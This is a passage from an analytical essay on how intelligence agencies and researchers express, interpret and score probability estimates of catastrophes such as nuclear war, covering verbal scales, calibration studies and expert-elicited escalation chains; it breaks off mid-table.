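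An analyst could use the same format for a conditional estimate: "Out of 100 autumns that began like this one, the front would collapse in 10, and in 5 of those 10 there would be a nuclear detonation." This wording would make it hard for a reader to lose track of the condition. But the format might help less here than it did for the students, because a hundred versions of the same war are harder to picture than the group of surveyed men they were counting.

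### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a related problem among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In scenario exercises, the experts worked through several possible futures in detail and judged how likely each was. Only one of the futures could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to no more than 100%, but the experts' totals were higher. Each future seemed more plausible once they had imagined how it might come about, and they did not lower their estimates for the others to compensate.

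Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities to four possible states of a war at the end of the year: 40% to a stalemate, 40% to a ceasefire, 30% to a collapse without nuclear use and 20% to a collapse with it. The total is 130%. Dividing every figure by 1.3 lowers the last to about 15%, but this assumes that the analyst inflated all four in proportion. If only the nuclear scenario was described at length and in vivid detail, 15% is still too high.

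A conditional estimate can reasonably use a detailed condition, but vivid detail can raise the estimate when the analyst goes on to judge how likely the condition is, or describes step by step how a leader might order a nuclear strike after a collapse. A second team asked to describe how the same leader might hold back would probably find that story convincing too. If the first team gives a 50% chance of a strike and the second gives a 75% chance of restraint, the estimates add up to 125%, so at least one team has let its story raise its number. An agency that commissioned only the first team would not see this inconsistency.

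Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that few experts spontaneously considered how likely an event would be if their own understanding of the world was wrong. For example, an expert might be 80% sure of a theory that puts the chance of nuclear use after a collapse at 60%, while the main rival theory puts it at 10%. The expert's estimate should be 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 50%. An expert who ignores the rival theory will report 60%, and the reader won't see that this figure is conditional on the theory as well as on the collapse.

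### What readers take a word to mean

According to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), virtually all the intelligence organisations that adopted policies on probability after the intelligence failure over Iraq chose verbal scales like the American and British ones. These scales work only if readers give each word its official meaning, and many do not.

The gap between official and ordinary meanings is widest for some of the words that matter most in warnings. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) cites typical interpretations that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz collected in 1990. Readers took "likely" to mean 69%, which is within the official American range, but they took "unlikely" to mean 16%, which is below its official range of 20% to 45%. An American analyst who thinks the chance of a nuclear strike is 40% and follows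 the rules will write "unlikely", and an ordinary reader may think the risk is less than half as large. Readers took "almost certain" to mean 86%, barely more than the 85% for "very likely", although its official range starts at 95%.

How people read a probability term also depends on what it describes. In an experiment published in 2015, Mandel found that participants distinguished less well between terms for high and low probability when the terms described a failure than when they described a success. People also can't rely on their sense of having understood each other, because it is unrelated to whether they have. Kent's colleagues, for example, did not notice how widely they disagreed about what "a serious possibility" meant.

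People interpret a probability word more accurately when its official range is printed next to it. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, and asked what numbers "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" stood for. One group had no guidance, another could consult the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and a third saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". The third group came closest to the official meanings and gave the narrowest ranges. Later studies found the same advantage, including one with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages. An intelligence report that explains its terms on a separate page is similar to the version the second group read.

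Bonnie Wintle and colleagues extended the finding to the American intelligence scale in 2019. They measured how much of a term's official range the reader's own range covered. A reader who took "even chance" to mean 45–55% would have scored only 50% against an official range of 40–60%, even though every value was inside it. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) re-analysed the data without this penalty. Agreement rose for every format but was still higher when the text included numbers. Mandel and Irwin upheld the original conclusion that intelligence agencies' current methods do not get writers and readers to agree on what the words mean.

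Agencies could also choose words that people already understand in the intended way. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from people's own interpretations of the terms. Participants understood these better than the scales of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. According to the paper's supplement (Ho, 2017), the climate scale had four phrases that covered 0 to 100% without gaps, and the second study tested intelligence analysts with various levels of experience. The analysts' results are more relevant to government than results from the general public, although they show how analysts understand one another rather than how ministers understand them.

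Some evidence also supports giving the number without a verbal label. In 2016, Peter Knapp and colleagues told some people that a side effect of a cancer treatment was "common", with a frequency of up to 1 in 10, and told others only the frequency. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the group given the label overestimated it by much more, and its estimates varied more. People in that group seem to have given the label more weight than the number.

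A probability word can also suggest what to do. In the second of two experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that words conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, and that numbers did the reverse. "It is unlikely that he will use a nuclear weapon" sounds like permission to proceed, while "there is a 30% chance that he will" sounds like a warning, even though the official American definition of "unlikely" includes 30%. This gives agencies that want to leave policy to policymakers a reason to prefer numbers.

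### The objection about false precision

Many intelligence practitioners still distrust numerical probabilities. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warned that they convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in the 1970s, but by 2015 it was telling its analysts that it did not condone them. Skeptics fear that a leader who hears "65%" will assume the estimate rests on solid evidence and take risks that he or she would not have taken after hearing "likely".

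Friedman and colleagues tested this in 2015 on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, most of them lieutenant colonels or colonels, and on 3,017 members of the public recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations and rated their support for each on a seven-point scale. One operation was a raid to free three American hostages from a compound in Syria. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see every probability either in words or as a percentage. In the middle version of this scenario, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be in the compound, and if they were there, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to rescue them alive.

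| Participants | Number | Effect of percentages on support, middle version of the raid | Effect across all operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, National War College | 208 | −0.92 points | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Officials, Air University | 199 | −0.81 points | These officials saw only the raid |
| Public, online | 1,458 | −0.98 points | −0.45 points |

Percentages did not make participants more willing to act. If readers gave numbers too much weight, percentages should also have made good odds look better and bad odds look worse, but they did neither. The Air University officials were more willing to wait for further information when they saw percentages, with average support for delay rising from 3.14 to 4.11 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the practitioners' fear, and part of that evidence comes from officials, the relevant group.

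It is weaker evidence that numbers make officials more cautious. For the War College officials, the effect was clear only in the middle version of the raid, and there is a simpler explanation for it. The researchers converted each word to a percentage using a scale that divides 0 to 100% into seven equal parts, so "unlikely" civilian deaths or injuries became a 35% chance. If the participants who saw words took "unlikely" to mean about 16%, as Mosteller and Youtz's figures suggest, then those who saw percentages were judging a more dangerous raid, and it was sensible for them to be less enthusiastic about it.

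The evidence supports the objection more strongly for the people who produce estimates. In the second experiment, the War College officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others with one of seven phrases. To keep the comparison fair, Friedman and colleagues converted all answers, numerical and verbal, to the same seven values for each question. They then scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better.

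The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the gap among the public was 11%. The percentages were too extreme. On average, the officials' percentages were 26 points from 50%, while their phrases were only 19 points away. The weakest participants accounted for most of the gap, and in the better-scoring half of each sample the format made no significant difference. The gap also depends on how the phrases are converted to numbers, and using the ranges from the official American scale reduced it to 8% among the officials. Perhaps those who used phrases avoided "remote" and "almost certain", and so looked more careful than they were.

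These officials were not necessarily trained intelligence analysts, and the fault may be easy to correct. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

Much of this evidence concerns probabilities in the middle of the range, whereas estimates of catastrophe are often very low. Collins and Mandel did test low probabilities, but they measured the forecaster's credibility. People found forecasters who had used numbers more credible when an event judged improbable happened anyway, and those who had used words more credible when it did not. Most catastrophes that analysts call improbable do not happen, so an analyst concerned with reputation would usually do better to use words.

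### Whether readers merge likelihood and confidence

People separated likelihood from analytic confidence fairly well in experiments designed to test whether they could. ODNI bans putting the two in one sentence on the assumption that readers would otherwise confuse them. Ordinary language does encourage this confusion, since people asked by a pollster how confident they are that a statement is true usually answer with a probability.

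Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into three parts: how far a judgement rests on evidence about the particular case, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how much new information might change the estimate. The third part affects timing, because a leader has good reason to delay a decision if a new source next week could move a 50% estimate to 10% or 90%, but little reason if the estimate is unlikely to change.

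In their first experiment, with officials recruited through the National War College, each of the three parts separately affected how the officials evaluated decisions. In the second, inexperienced members of the public could consistently distinguish the three parts when making political forecasts. Both groups could therefore treat confidence as separate from likelihood. But the researchers had described each part to them, whereas an intelligence report usually gives only a phrase such as "moderate confidence". A reader who has to guess what that means might still treat it as a lower probability.

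Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a briefing in which the distinction influenced a president. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told George W. Bush that a building in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme. Hayden remembers saying "Of course it is", but he could give the judgement only with low confidence because his analysts could not find the programme's other parts. Bush replied that he would not bomb the site because his policy allowed strikes only against an imminent threat. The National Intelligence University researchers would have called near-certainty with low confidence nonsense, but Bush had no difficulty using it. He asked whether the evidence could justify an attack, which is a different question from whether the judgement was probably true.

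### Whether readers keep the condition

The most important question about conditional estimates is whether people who read "50% if the front collapses" still remember the "if" when they make a decision. Friedman and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing this. Their hostage scenario gave a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they were, so the chance that the raid would find and rescue them there was 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. Participants who forgot the condition would have put it at 80%. The researchers asked about support for the raid, not this probability, so the answers do not show how many participants made the mistake. The scenario also stated both numbers and repeated the condition in a summary, which made it much easier to read correctly than a leaked estimate that gives no probability for the condition.

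Theory gives some reason to worry that readers will overlook the condition attached to an estimate. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, applies fuzzy-trace theory, which stresses conveying the gist of a message, meaning its bottom line in context. He also points out that decision-makers usually cannot see the assumptions behind an analysis. A reader whose gist is "even odds of nuclear war" has lost the condition. A briefer could try to make the condition part of the gist, for example by saying first that the danger lies in trapping the Russian army and then giving the 50%.

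A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell one group of officials only that the chance of nuclear use is 50% if there is a collapse. They could give a second group the same estimate, along with the 10% chance of a collapse and the 1% chance of nuclear use without one. The next day they would ask everyone for the overall chance of nuclear use. Officials in the second group who remembered the condition should answer about 6%, and an answer near 50% from either group would suggest that the official had dropped the condition. The researchers could then have each official brief a colleague from memory and ask the colleague the same question, since people often left out the condition when they passed on the 2022 estimate.

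## Track records: what happens when estimates are scored

A reader can understand an estimate and still be misled because the estimate is wrong. The most direct way to learn how often estimates are wrong is to compare many of them with what happened. Researchers have done this for thousands of judgements by officials and analysts, but hardly ever for conditional estimates of catastrophe.

### Calibration and the Brier score

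Analysts are *well calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time, events they give 20% occur about 20% of the time, and so on. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose three analysts forecast the same 20 events, of which 14 occur.

| Analyst | Probabilities given | Events that occurred | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all 20 | 14 | 0.21 |
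| B | 90% for ten, 50% for the other ten | 9 and 5 | 0.17 |
| C | 90% for all 20 | 14 | 0.25 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and each score in the table is an average over all 20 forecasts. Each of C's forecasts scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event occurs and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, so the average is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would get the same score.

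A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts are more useful because they separate the likely events from the toss-ups. Statisticians call this *discrimination*, and they split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that occur, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the share of events that occurred in each of an analyst's groups and the overall share. In B's two groups, 90% and 50% of events occurred, compared with 70% overall, so B's discrimination is 0.04, which lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.17. C's discrimination is zero, and a calibration error of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 raises C's score to 0.25.

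### Officials answering survey questions

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four military colleges in North America and Europe, and 73% were serving in the military. For each of 30 to 40 statements, the officials estimated the chance that it was true, making 63,130 judgements in total. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgements were forecasts.

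The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their calibration error outweighed this discrimination. They also did worse than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of geopolitical forecasting. According to Friedman, events to which the volunteers gave 95% occurred about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

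The officials were also too ready to believe what a question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that, for example, ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they came to 110%, and the total was too high for 244 of 280 questions. Friedman had not asked these officials to imagine a detailed scenario, so vivid detail cannot be the only reason people's probabilities add up to more than 100%.

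Friedman's two-minute training had officials read about earlier groups' overconfidence before taking the survey. The 689 officials randomly chosen for the training had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not receive it. Almost all of the improvement came from caution. Trained officials' answers were an average of 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the others. That is a good result for two minutes of training, but 0.274 is still worse than the score for always answering 50%. Each official took only one survey, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

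### Forecasts that analysts wrote for their government

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found nearly the opposite. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011 for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves senior officials across the Canadian government. The analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa, gave each forecast a numerical probability in the internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports used only words. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the division determined the outcomes of the forecasts.

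Of the analysts' forecasts, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which is uncertainty (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). The small calibration error came mostly from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely occurred more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely occurred less often. They were most underconfident about difficult questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers.

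Mandel and Barnes also tested a simple correction that made every forecast more extreme, turning 75% into 90%, for example. It reduced the typical gap between the forecast probability and how often events occurred from about 13 percentage points to less than 5. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts. The correction would have made the officials in Friedman's survey even more overconfident. It would also be a poor rule for warnings of catastrophe because it turns 10% into 0%, so a leader would no longer hear about a 10% chance of war.

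The result does not depend much on which forecasts Mandel and Barnes left out. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. Including these with partial marks raised the Brier score to 0.090. Counting forecasts that used words such as "could" as 50% raised it to 0.097, which is still good. In a follow-up, Mandel and Barnes (2017) converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts to numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. Analysts did as well on the key judgements at the front of reports as on the rest. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* treats this as evidence against the idea that they scored well mainly because the topics were easy.

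### Why the two records differ

The officials in Friedman's survey answered alone, quickly and with nothing at stake. A Canadian analyst's forecast went to a manager and often to other experts, and Mandel and Barnes regard it as the organisation's product rather than one person's opinion. They think the analysts were cautious partly because they had to defend their judgements to sceptical readers.

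The questions also differed. Friedman's officials had to answer whatever the survey asked, including questions far from their own work, while the Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well and could leave out anything they felt unable to judge. Intelligence reports also contain many judgements that no one would dispute. *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* (Smith, 1969), a CIA article by someone who helped produce such estimates, compares a score based on all of a report's judgements to a professional baseball team's batting average against amateurs. Easy judgements don't fully explain the Canadian results, because even the forecasts that experts coded as difficult separated events from non-events well.

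Official review does not always produce good calibration. Friedman cites two studies of US intelligence. Nicholas Miller analysed 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasts by US analysts and found them poorly calibrated overall. The Canadian result therefore shows what a specialised unit can achieve on its regular subjects. An estimate that officials produce overnight in a nuclear crisis, about a decision with no close precedent, may have more in common with the survey answers.

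### Rigour and accuracy

The analytic standards in ODNI's ICD 203 could improve accuracy as well as clarity. Manger and van der Weide (2025) tested this in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, using 105 reports from a training course for intelligence analysts in the Dutch armed forces. They rated each report from 0 to 21 on seven of the nine standards, then checked whether its prediction had come true.

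More rigorous reports were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of −0.36 between the rigour rating and the Brier score, where lower scores are better. Reports whose predictions succeeded also had clearly higher rigour ratings than those whose predictions failed. But following the standards may not have caused the improvement, because a capable analyst may both write more carefully and forecast better. The ratings for describing sources and for considering alternatives had no significant relationship with the Brier score. About 30% of the predicted events occurred, so the trainees' average score of 0.185 was only slightly better than the roughly 0.2 they would have scored by giving every event a 30% chance.

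About a quarter of the reports gave an even chance. Only 28% of the events they covered occurred, and those reports were rated less rigorous than the ones with successful predictions. Some trainees may have written "even chance" to mean "I don't know", the same ambiguity as in Obama's "50–50".

### Conditions that never occur

Neither of these studies of reports scored conditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes collected 3,881 judgements, of which 15%, or about 580, were conditional, but the analysts had not put numbers on them. Manger and van der Weide found two conditional forecasts and excluded both.

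Smith once tried to score National Intelligence Estimates and found it impossible, partly because they contained many "contingency" estimates. If the contingency does not occur, nobody can check what would have followed. The 50% estimate of 2022 cannot count for or against the analysts who made it, because its condition did not occur.

Smith also asks whether an estimate that an event had a 60% chance of occurring was right if the United States then prevented the event, perhaps by acting on the estimate itself. More useful warnings are therefore less likely to leave a result that anyone can score. Conditional estimates face this problem in two ways, since a leader can try to prevent the condition as well as the event.

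Even when the condition does occur, a single outcome is weak evidence of an estimate's accuracy. A 50% estimate gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens next, so the outcome helps only in comparing it with another estimate. If another agency had said 30%, a nuclear strike after the collapse would favour the 50% estimate by 0.50/0.30, or about 1.7 to 1, while no strike would favour the 30% estimate by 0.70/0.50, or 1.4 to 1. It would take 34 collapses, half of them followed by a nuclear strike, to favour 50% over 30% by about 19 to 1.

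### The arithmetic of rare events

Overall estimates of a rare catastrophe have a different problem. Every year tests them, but a year without the event says almost nothing about which of two low estimates is better. Suppose that one group puts the annual risk of nuclear war at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, five times as high. If the risk is the same every year, the chances of a hundred years without a war are:

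- at 0.3% a year, 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 74%;
- at 1.5% a year, 0.985¹⁰⁰ = 22%.

A century of peace therefore favours the lower figure by only about 3.4 to 1. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would end the century 77% sure of the lower one. The evidence would take almost 250 peaceful years to reach 20 to 1. A century with exactly one war would favour the higher figure by 1.5 to 1.

In practice the evidence is even weaker, because the risk changes as weapons, governments and alliances change. Peace in the first decades of the century is therefore weak evidence about the risk in the last ones. Brier scores do not solve the problem. In each year without a war, the lower estimate scores 0.000009 and the higher one 0.000225. A forecaster who said 0% every year would beat both until a war began.

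### What partial scores can establish

Agencies could still score conditional estimates about less extreme events. They could ask analysts many short-term questions, such as whether a government will call up reservists within a month if it loses a certain town, and score only the answers whose conditions occurred. If the Canadian analysts had given numbers for their 580 conditional forecasts, and the conditions had occurred for only a tenth of them, 58 could have been scored. That is enough to detect overconfidence as severe as Friedman found, but too few to detect a slight bias.

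Pooling many questions also helps with low probabilities. Out of 1,000 unrelated events to which analysts give a 1.5% chance, about 15 should occur, and if only 3 do, their estimates are too high. This would show whether the analysts use small percentages sensibly, but not whether they understand how a particular leader would react to a military disaster. The scored questions would come mostly from common conditions, while questions about the most dangerous conditions would usually be void. If the towns fell for all sorts of reasons, the scores would not test what would happen if an outside power forced their loss.

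Analysts can also score forecasts of intermediate events, the steps that would come before a catastrophe. An analyst might estimate a 50% chance that a government uses a nuclear warhead after a collapse by multiplying a 60% chance that it moves warheads out of storage by an 83% chance that it uses one after moving them. Governments raise alert levels and move weapons more often than they fire them, so analysts can build a record on the first step. But an analyst who always predicted the first step correctly could still be badly wrong about the second, for which there would be no record. Forecasts about the misuse of AI have the same gap, since a laboratory trial can test how much AI helps people with biology but not whether anyone would use that help to kill.

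Agencies could also give more weight to people who have forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* is a rare test of this idea. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people for short-term forecasts and for estimates of long-term risks from nuclear war, pandemics, AI and climate change. They included experts in these subjects and *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. So far 38 of the 172 questions have known answers.

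The participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-term risks, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would have done little to settle whether the high or the low estimates were better. The most and least accurate groups of participants also differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts, which requires no past record, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

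Accuracy also varied by subject. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. This is some reason to give superforecasters less weight on AI, but it is weaker evidence than four independent mistakes, because rapid progress in language models probably affected several of the answers.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not occur. An agency that weighted forecasters by such records could favour people who never warn of anything. The Brier score hardly penalises these people even when unlikely events do occur. Over 1,000 events with a true chance of 1.5% each, a forecast of 1.5% would average about 0.0148 and a forecast of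 0% would average 0.0150. A logarithmic score would give the 0% forecast an unlimited penalty the first time one of these events occurred.

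## Elicited probabilities and risk models for nuclear war and terrorism

Estimates of the probability of nuclear war are hard to score against outcomes, so researchers have examined the reasoning behind them instead. They use *elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Often they ask for the probability of each step on the path to a catastrophe, given the steps before it, and multiply the answers.

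### The Carnegie workshops

In 2024 Kwong and colleagues held three one-day workshops on how a crisis between the United States and a nuclear-armed adversary might escalate, one each for North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including nuclear policy specialists, country experts and forecasters with strong records. James Acton, one of the organisers, had said publicly in March 2022 that he was sceptical of efforts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear use.

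Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. In one of them, the United States prepares to base nuclear warheads in South Korea. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise and misses, an allied strike on the missile battery kills 12 North Korean soldiers, and North Korean missiles then kill 13 people at an air base. The participants estimated how likely each crisis was to escalate through six thresholds:

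- Threshold 0: the initial crisis, with 25 deaths
- Threshold 1: 100 additional deaths
- Threshold 2: the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- Threshold 3: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- Threshold 4: the United States uses a nuclear weapon
- Threshold 5: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state

Kwong and colleagues write p(m,n) for the chance that a crisis escalates to threshold n, given that it has reached threshold m. For example, p(2,3) is the chance that an adversary whose forces are on alert then uses a nuclear weapon in the region. Participants had to estimate the probabilities of the five steps between neighbouring thresholds. They could also estimate any of the ten steps that skip thresholds, such as p(0,5), which goes straight from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state. Participants discussed how each step might happen but kept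 their estimates private to avoid copying one another.

"Nuclear use" in the study means any detonation outside the adversary's own territory, including a test over empty ocean. Participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way an adversary would cross threshold 3. The study's figures for "nuclear war" therefore include crises in which a single warhead explodes without killing anyone.

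### How five steps multiply

If a crisis can climb only one threshold at a time, the chance that it ends in an attack on a US state is

p(0,1) × p(1,2) × p(2,3) × p(3,4) × p(4,5)

If each of the five steps has a probability of 10%, the overall probability is 1 in 100,000, and if each has a probability of 1%, it is 1 in 10 billion. On the official American scale, 10% is "very unlikely" and 1% is "almost no chance", which are neighbouring terms. Two analysts who differ by one term at each step could therefore disagree 100,000-fold about the probability of the outcome.

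The participants disagreed far more than that. In one of the China crises, their highest and lowest estimates for an attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 billion billion. Kwong and colleagues calculate that if the crisis started afresh every second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be 11 seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

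Part of that gap has no practical meaning, because someone who estimates 1 in 10 billion and someone who estimates 1 in a quadrillion both think the danger is negligible. But an average wait of 11 seconds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, which no government would ignore. Even excluding the highest and lowest 15% of estimates, Kwong and colleagues found that the disagreement covered many orders of magnitude. It was too wide for them to tell whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with Russia or China. Participants' area of expertise was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was.

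Professional forecasters can disagree widely when they work without regional specialists. Kwong and colleagues cite eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear detonation over London. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

When answers differ this much, the combined estimate depends heavily on which average is used. If one expert says 1 in 100,000 and another says 1 in 10 billion, their ordinary average is about 1 in 200,000, while their geometric mean is about 1 in 32 million. A briefer could honestly report either as the experts' combined view.

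Kwong and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works, which they think forecasting merely revealed. They are probably right about much of the spread, but the exercise itself may have added to it. Some participants arrived not knowing what a conditional probability was, and some still struggled after practising. A small misjudgement repeated at every step compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. Researchers could measure this effect by also asking participants directly for the probability of an attack on a US state and comparing the answer with the product of their estimates for each step.

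### Doubtful in discussion, confident on paper

Sixteen routes lead from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state, depending on which thresholds the crisis skips. In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to predict which route a crisis would take, but their probability estimates reflected much more confidence. If an all-out war did occur, the average participant's estimates gave a 70–75% chance that it would have come by the route that person considered most likely. If all the routes were equally likely, that chance would be 6.25%.

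Participants were confident about different routes. For each crisis, their estimates implied between five and eight "most likely" routes. In one North Korean crisis, one participant's estimates gave a 99.999% chance that an attack on a US state would come directly from the initial crisis. Another's implied that the crisis was certain to pass through every threshold in turn.

Among participants who filled in at least one optional step, Kwong and colleagues found no relationship between how many they filled in and how much they favoured one route. This suggests that the preference did not arise simply because participants left optional steps blank, which would leave only one route. Round numbers may partly explain it. People tend to think in figures such as 10% and 1%, and a route that is ten times as likely as its only rival has a 91% share. A participant could write down those numbers without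 feeling 91% sure about that route.

Participants agreed somewhat more about what would follow a first nuclear detonation. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war would most probably stop after the adversary used nuclear weapons in the region, and was least likely to end in an attack on a US state. They disagreed about whether the origin of the crisis would still matter after the first detonation. One participant gave the same chances of further escalation in all four North Korean crises. Another expected three of the four to unfold almost identically before a first detonation but differently after it.

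### Where the experts agreed

Kwong and colleagues also calculated how much the chance of an attack on a US state would fall if the probability of any one step fell by 1%. This shows which steps are most worth preventing, and participants can agree on that even if they disagreed about the total risk. On average, the last three steps were the most worth preventing: from US nuclear use to an attack on a US state, from the adversary's regional use to US use, and from a nuclear alert to regional use.

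This agreement is partly built into the method. If a crisis can follow only one route, cutting the probability of any step by 1% cuts the total risk by 1%, so every step has the same value. With several routes, a step's value equals the share of the total risk that passes through it, so late steps have high values because most routes include them. Suppose 70% of the risk follows the route through every threshold and 30% goes straight from the initial crisis to a nuclear alert, then continues upward. Cutting the probability of the last step by 1% reduces the total risk by 1%, while the same cut to the first step, reaching 100 deaths, reduces it by only 0.7%.

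People may also not know how to make a high-scoring step less likely. When the organisers told participants which step mattered most according to their own estimates and asked for one practical way to prevent it, participants often struggled to answer. Most suggested measures they would probably have recommended anyway, such as hotlines or changes in military posture.

Kwong and colleagues found one early step more promising. The estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. Analysts can study several real cases in which governments alerted nuclear forces. Preventing an early alert is also easier to imagine than restraining two countries that have already exchanged nuclear strikes.

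### What a chain can leave out

Dividing a catastrophe into steps shows where experts disagree. Two experts may both call full-scale nuclear war "very unlikely", but one doubts a leader would use a nuclear weapon at all, while the other expects a first use but thinks both sides would stop there. Those beliefs justify different policies, and a single overall estimate would hide the difference.

But a chain includes only the routes that somebody thought of, and omitting a route can only lower the total. The route of five steps at 10% each has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding a 0.1% chance that a false warning leads directly to an attack on a US state raises the total to about 1 in 1,000, so an analyst who left out the false warning would have missed 99% of the risk.

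Treating connected steps as independent can also lower the estimate. Suppose an analyst does not know whether a leader is reckless, with a 10% chance of taking each step, or cautious, with a 1% chance, and thinks the two equally likely. The average chance at each step is 5.5%, and multiplying it across five steps gives about 1 in 2 million. But because the same leader takes every step, the correct answer is half of 1 in 100,000 plus half of 1 in 10 billion, or about 1 in 200,000, which is ten times higher. If the leader has already taken two steps, he or she is probably reckless, so the analyst should give each later step a higher probability than 5.5%.

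A 2012 break-in at the Y-12 site in Tennessee had this structure. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters passed through three layers of alarmed fencing at the site, where the United States stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. Multiplying a 10% chance of passing each layer would have given a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three. But the layers shared a weakness. According to the National Academies committee's 2023 report, the site had combined a new alarm system with the old one to save money, which produced about ten times as many false alarms as before.

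*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Hu, Kamel and Story (2025), shows how much can depend on which links an analyst draws. They asked 20 experts and forecasters for the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030, and the combined answer was 1.3%. A 2024 study with about 150 participants arrived at 1%. The combined answers are close, but individuals within either group may have disagreed widely.

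The participants then voted the deployment of US nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific the most important risk factor. Hu and colleagues built a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that links events through conditional probabilities. In this network, a war over Taiwan or Korea affects the risk of a nuclear exchange only by making a US deployment more likely.

| Scenario | Chance of US nuclear deployment | Chance of a US–China nuclear exchange before 2030 |
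|---|---|---|
| China takes control of Taiwan by force | 38% | 2.0% |
| China tries to take Taiwan and fails | 15% | 1.5% |
| The US deploys nuclear weapons in the region | Assumed | 3.4% |
| The US does not deploy them | Assumed not to happen | 1.1% |

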